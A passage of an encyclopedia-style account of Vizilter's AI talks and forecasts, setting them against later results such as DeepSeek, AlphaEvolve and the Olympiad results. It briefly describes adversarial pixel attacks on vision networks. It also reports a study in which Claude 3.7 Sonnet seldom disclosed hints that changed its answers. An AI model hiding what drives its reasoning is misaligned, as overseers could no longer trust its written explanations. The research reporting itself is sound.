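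The slides contain no argument against the fear of enslavement. That fear is easy to dismiss for the "weak" systems Vizilter was forecasting, which would recognise vehicles and plan routes. But he also rejected the idea that real AI is impossible, and if it is possible, there is more reason to ask what it might do.

The dangers he took seriously were more immediate, and he drew them from a computer vision conference held in late 2019. The first was attacks on networks, in which an attacker changes an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network gives a wrong answer. One way to do this is to reverse the training method by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels to increase the error. Vizilter showed attacks on image recognition, image search and the estimation of movement in video, which driverless cars can use. He warned that an attack on movement estimation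 could cause a fatal accident.

Fake data worried him too. One new system could learn to generate realistic images from a single picture, and another could transfer a dancer's movements to someone else. He called the possibilities for manipulation "practically unlimited" and listed exposing fakes as an open problem. He also wrote that practical applications were "catastrophically" short of real data and that promising training methods needed too much computing power. All of these concerns were about people misusing AI or about systems working badly, and he did not discuss an AI with aims of its own.

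The open problems Vizilter listed suggest that two of the criticisms he called myths are partly true. If a few altered pixels can fool a network, there is some truth to the criticism that networks are unreliable. He also hoped for progress in explaining how networks reason, which would hardly be needed if the "black box" were only a myth.

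## Statements on general AI since 2023

In January 2020, Vizilter expected networks that work on graphs to bring deep learning into new fields. By 4 June 2024, when he spoke at HSE University again, he had given up part of that idea. His slides, an extended version of the talk, outlined five tracks, but he marked two of them, large language models and "LLM agents, general AI (AGI)", as "not today". His views on general AI therefore appear only in remarks on slides about vision and games, and in a closing part with a forecast and a list of questions.

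### The mistake about graph networks

Vizilter wrote that in 2016–2019 "we", presumably he and his colleagues, had seen graph networks as the main way past the limits of deep learning, but added, "But we were wrong!" The limit, which he had described in 2020, was that a recognition network has no model of how the objects in a scene relate. A graph network seemed to offer such a model, with nodes for the objects and links for their relations.

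Transformers took over this role. In a graph network, someone usually has to decide beforehand which elements to link. A transformer starts with every element linked to every other and learns how much each link matters. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight that element $i$ gives to element $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of numbers that the network computes from the two elements. In the sentence "The drone hit the tower because it was flying too low", the network can learn to connect "it" strongly with "drone" and weakly with "tower". Nobody draws that link by hand.

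Vizilter's mistake was arguably smaller than he made it sound, since a transformer is mathematically a graph network with all its elements connected. He wrongly thought that the structure had to be there from the start.

He also updated his slide on visual questions. He kept the line "2017: AI-1 meets AI-2" and added beside it, under 2021, that such questions had once seemed to need knowledge bases and logic programming but that transformers now handled them.

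Another of his examples, DeepMind's DreamerV3, learned a model of the world of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. Given five frames and a series of actions, it could predict the next 45 steps. It used such predictions to choose its moves and obtained a diamond, which takes a long chain of steps, without first being trained on videos of people playing. DreamerV3 was not built on a transformer, so transformers were not the only architecture that helped fill the gap he saw in 2020.

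### Language models as programmers and agents

Ghost in the Minecraft, a 2023 system that plays Minecraft, led Vizilter to make a forecast. It has a strategist that divides the goal into parts, a tactician that plans the actions, a player that carries them out and an observer that describes what happened. All four are requests to the same language model, GPT-3.5. They work in a loop until they reach the goal, and the system improves by recording what worked, without changing the network's weights. Its success rate at obtaining the diamond was 47.5 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

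Vizilter compared using an LLM to programming in Prolog, a language in which a programmer enters facts and rules and then asks questions. With an LLM, training supplies the facts. He forecast that "LLM programmers", who write requests in ordinary language, would largely replace Python programmers "in the near future".

He was right about how people would work. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for describing a program to an LLM and accepting the code almost unread. But the LLMs usually wrote that code in Python or another ordinary programming language, and serious projects still needed people who could check it. Minecraft was also a relatively easy test, because its players have documented it thoroughly and the system could consult their online encyclopedia.

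Vizilter also saw this as an answer to the "black box" complaint, since the opaque LLM produces "transparent" rules that a person can read. That is true of the plan, but less so of the reasons behind it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

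On 20 June 2024, at the control conference, Vizilter asked whether on-board control systems could use LLMs, and answered "YES!" One of his two examples of large models on small hardware was a 175-billion-parameter model that ran on a single graphics processor and produced one token (a word or part of a word) per second. That rate was the total for 144 texts generated at once, so each text grew by one token every 2.4 minutes, which is too slow for control.

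The other example, Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini, produced more than 12 tokens per second on an iPhone. At that speed, a 30-token command takes about 2.5 seconds, during which an airliner flying at 250 metres per second travels 625 metres. That might be fast enough for changing a route, but hardly for steering. Both examples concern speed and memory, not the safety of the commands.

### The forecast of March 2023

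At the end of the HSE slides, Vizilter included a forecast that he dated March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and marked "purely IMHO" (in my humble opinion). He called it the "great unification":

| Date | What merges | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Types of deep learning, such as convolutional networks, transformers and reinforcement learning | Universal deep models |
| 2023 | Deep learning and the rest of machine learning, such as decision trees and logistic regression | Universal models |
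| 2025 | Machine learning (AI-2) and symbolic AI (AI-1) | Universal hybrid artificial intelligence |
| 2030 | Artificial and natural intelligence | Universal hybrid human-machine intelligence |

The merger within deep learning was already under way when he wrote this. In 2022 DeepMind had presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. But the merger was incomplete by his own account. Another part of the same slides is titled "CNN vs. Transformers: nothing is clear yet!", and its examples include convolutional networks that matched or outperformed transformers.

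The wider merger of machine learning did not happen in 2023. Decision trees remained a standard choice for tables of data, such as a bank's records of its borrowers. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a transformer that beat tree-based methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. The result counts in Vizilter's favour, but it came two years after his date and applies only to small tables. It also looks more like one method replacing another than a merger.

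The accuracy of the 2025 forecast depends on what "hybrid" means. AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system on Vizilter's slides, is fully hybrid. A symbolic program deduces facts about a geometry problem, and when it gets stuck, a language model suggests an extra point or line. AlphaGeometry came close to the level of a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But in July 2025, learned systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level on the Olympiad without AI-1. Each solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, with no symbolic program to do the deduction.

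The slides also contain a weaker version, in which symbolic methods, ordinary algorithms and mathematical models become tools for LLM agents and AGI. This version held up well, since by 2025 agents could run programs, search the web and use proof checkers.

Vizilter's list of what the hybrid should offer robots was more ambitious. The robots would work in new places, take on new tasks, learn how to learn and explain themselves, none of which an Olympiad paper tests.

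The 2030 forecast is not due yet, and it will be hard to judge. Vizilter described human-machine networks as an "amplifier of intelligence", an idea that the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby put forward in 1956. Ashby thought a machine could do this by selecting good options from many random ones. If a person consulting an LLM counts as such a network, it existed before Vizilter made the forecast. If the combination has to beat both people and machines working alone, chess is a discouraging precedent, because teams of people and programs once beat the best programs, but today's programs gain little from a human partner.

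None of the four dates is a date for AGI, although he mentioned AGI on the slide for 2025.

### Would progress slow down?

In the March 2023 slides, however, Vizilter also wrote that LLMs had already trained on most of the information humanity had accumulated. He called this a strong reason to expect the current, neural-network stage of the "AI revolution" to slow down or end. That would not rule out a merger of existing methods, which could happen even if none of them improved much.

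The premise was probably too strong. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion, a twentieth of that. The estimate also leaves out private documents and most video. Still, data is a real limit, because the best text is scarce and large models could use up the public stock within a few years.

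Vizilter's own slides include the stronger objection, which he credited to Alexander Novikov, a researcher at Google DeepMind. A newly trained LLM continues a text much like the average text on the internet. Better training data and human ratings can move it towards the best of the internet, but at most to the level of the best human answers. To go further, the LLM generates many solutions to a problem, a program tests them, and the LLM trains on those that pass. Each round makes good solutions more likely.

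The method works because checking is often easier than solving. If an LLM solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63% for 1,000 attempts and more than 99% for 5,000. AlphaCode 2, another of his examples, generated up to a million programs for one contest problem and discarded those that gave wrong output. The formula also shows that the method fails if $p$ is zero, however many attempts are made.

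In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed a large gain from this kind of training. It rewarded an existing LLM mainly for correct final answers, many of them to mathematics problems. The model's share of correct answers on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The improvement needed no new human writing, so it counts against Vizilter's forecast of a slowdown.

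Yang Yue and colleagues doubted that such training gives a model new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), they gave models many attempts at each problem. The retrained models did better with one attempt, but with hundreds, the original models caught up and often solved more. In the formula's terms, training had mostly raised $p$ where it was small, and had seldom raised it from zero.

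Vizilter's slides include FunSearch, a system in which an LLM writes programs, a second program scores them, and the LLM receives the best ones before it tries again. FunSearch found new constructions for a problem in combinatorics, which shows that search can find things no training text contains. Vizilter concluded that searching for a solution in the form of a program was "a universal scientific skill".

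In May 2025 Novikov and colleagues presented a successor, AlphaEvolve. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. But people had chosen the problem and supplied the scoring program, and both systems need such a program. Vizilter's argument could still hold for questions where nobody can write one, such as whether a policy is wise.

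By June 2024 he seems to have been less sure of a slowdown. He kept the old slide, but closed by asking whether to expect further rapid development or whether neural networks had nearly reached their potential.

### Questions about AGI and superhuman AI

That list has more than twenty questions. Some are practical, such as whether Russian developers should rely on domestic software. Others concern the technology itself, including whether LLMs can reason or only reproduce what they have memorised. Near the end, Vizilter asked whether AGI could be said to exist already and, if not, when to expect it.

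In 2020 Vizilter listed the belief that real AI already exists among the myths about the field. In 2024 he asked an audience whether it does, treating this as an open question. This is a change, but asking the question does not commit him to an answer, and the 2020 myth also included the claim that AI had "solved everything".

His last question, about superhuman AI, was whether a neural network could ever be so far ahead of people that they could not understand its plans, aims or decisions at all. He noted that AI already performed many tasks slightly better than people.

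The three are different problems. Few people can explain a chess program's moves, but everyone knows that it is trying to win. An AI with incomprehensible aims would be more worrying, because people could not tell whether its success was good for them. Vizilter did not draw this distinction or call such an AI dangerous. He also asked how to ensure trust and safety when neural networks control autonomous robots, which is closer to the concerns of his 2020 talk. His views on regulating AI are unconfirmed.

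### The remark in Samara

Vizilter made his boldest known statement about AI a few months later, at "Science of the Future – Science of the Young", a forum for young researchers. It ran from 29 October to 1 November 2024 and had more than 500 participants, according to Samara University's *For four days, the Samara Region Became the Scientific Mecca* (2024). On 31 October he sat on a panel called "Artificial Intelligence: Science or Engineering" with Sergei Markov of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and two developers of the Russian image generator Kandinsky.

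When a researcher asked whether AI would help with work in fields such as theoretical physics, Vizilter answered that AI had already reached the level of a postgraduate student and that he thought it would reach that of a professor the next year. The source is an undated Arabic article in the Algerian newspaper Echaab. The Russian original has not been found, so the exact wording is uncertain. The Arabic word translated here as "postgraduate" could mean a master's or a doctoral student.

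The article also mentions a complaint, apparently from the person who had asked the question, that AI often makes mistakes when analysing recent papers and interpreting their formulas. The reply, probably Vizilter's, was that AI had mastered many "tricks" of self-criticism and self-learning and was advancing very fast. These tricks resemble the methods on his June slides. One slide showed an LLM agent that writes down what went wrong and uses the note in its next attempt.

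Echaab also reports a much broader claim, that AI could replace people in every field in the very near future. It attributes this claim to the panel as a whole, and the individual remarks it quotes are narrower. Markov, for example, did not rule out that AI would soon take over much routine research. There is no good reason to attribute the broader claim to Vizilter.

The forecast for "next year", 2025, failed in theoretical physics. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), Minhui Zhu and colleagues tested LLMs on 71 unpublished physics problems, each comparable to a small research project for a beginner. The best model solved about 5% without tools and around 10% when it could write and run programs. By that measure, AI could not yet do postgraduate work reliably. The Olympiad results that year were far better, but Olympiad problems are meant for school pupils, and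 the people who set them already know the answers.

AI did better in research mathematics that year. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and beat it in several. Such improvements are publishable research, but here too people chose the problems and set up the scoring.

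A professor also decides which questions deserve years of work and trains the people who will pursue them, and AlphaEvolve's results are not evidence that it can do either. The results also don't settle the question from the audience in Samara, because a physics theory has to agree with experiments as well as mathematics.
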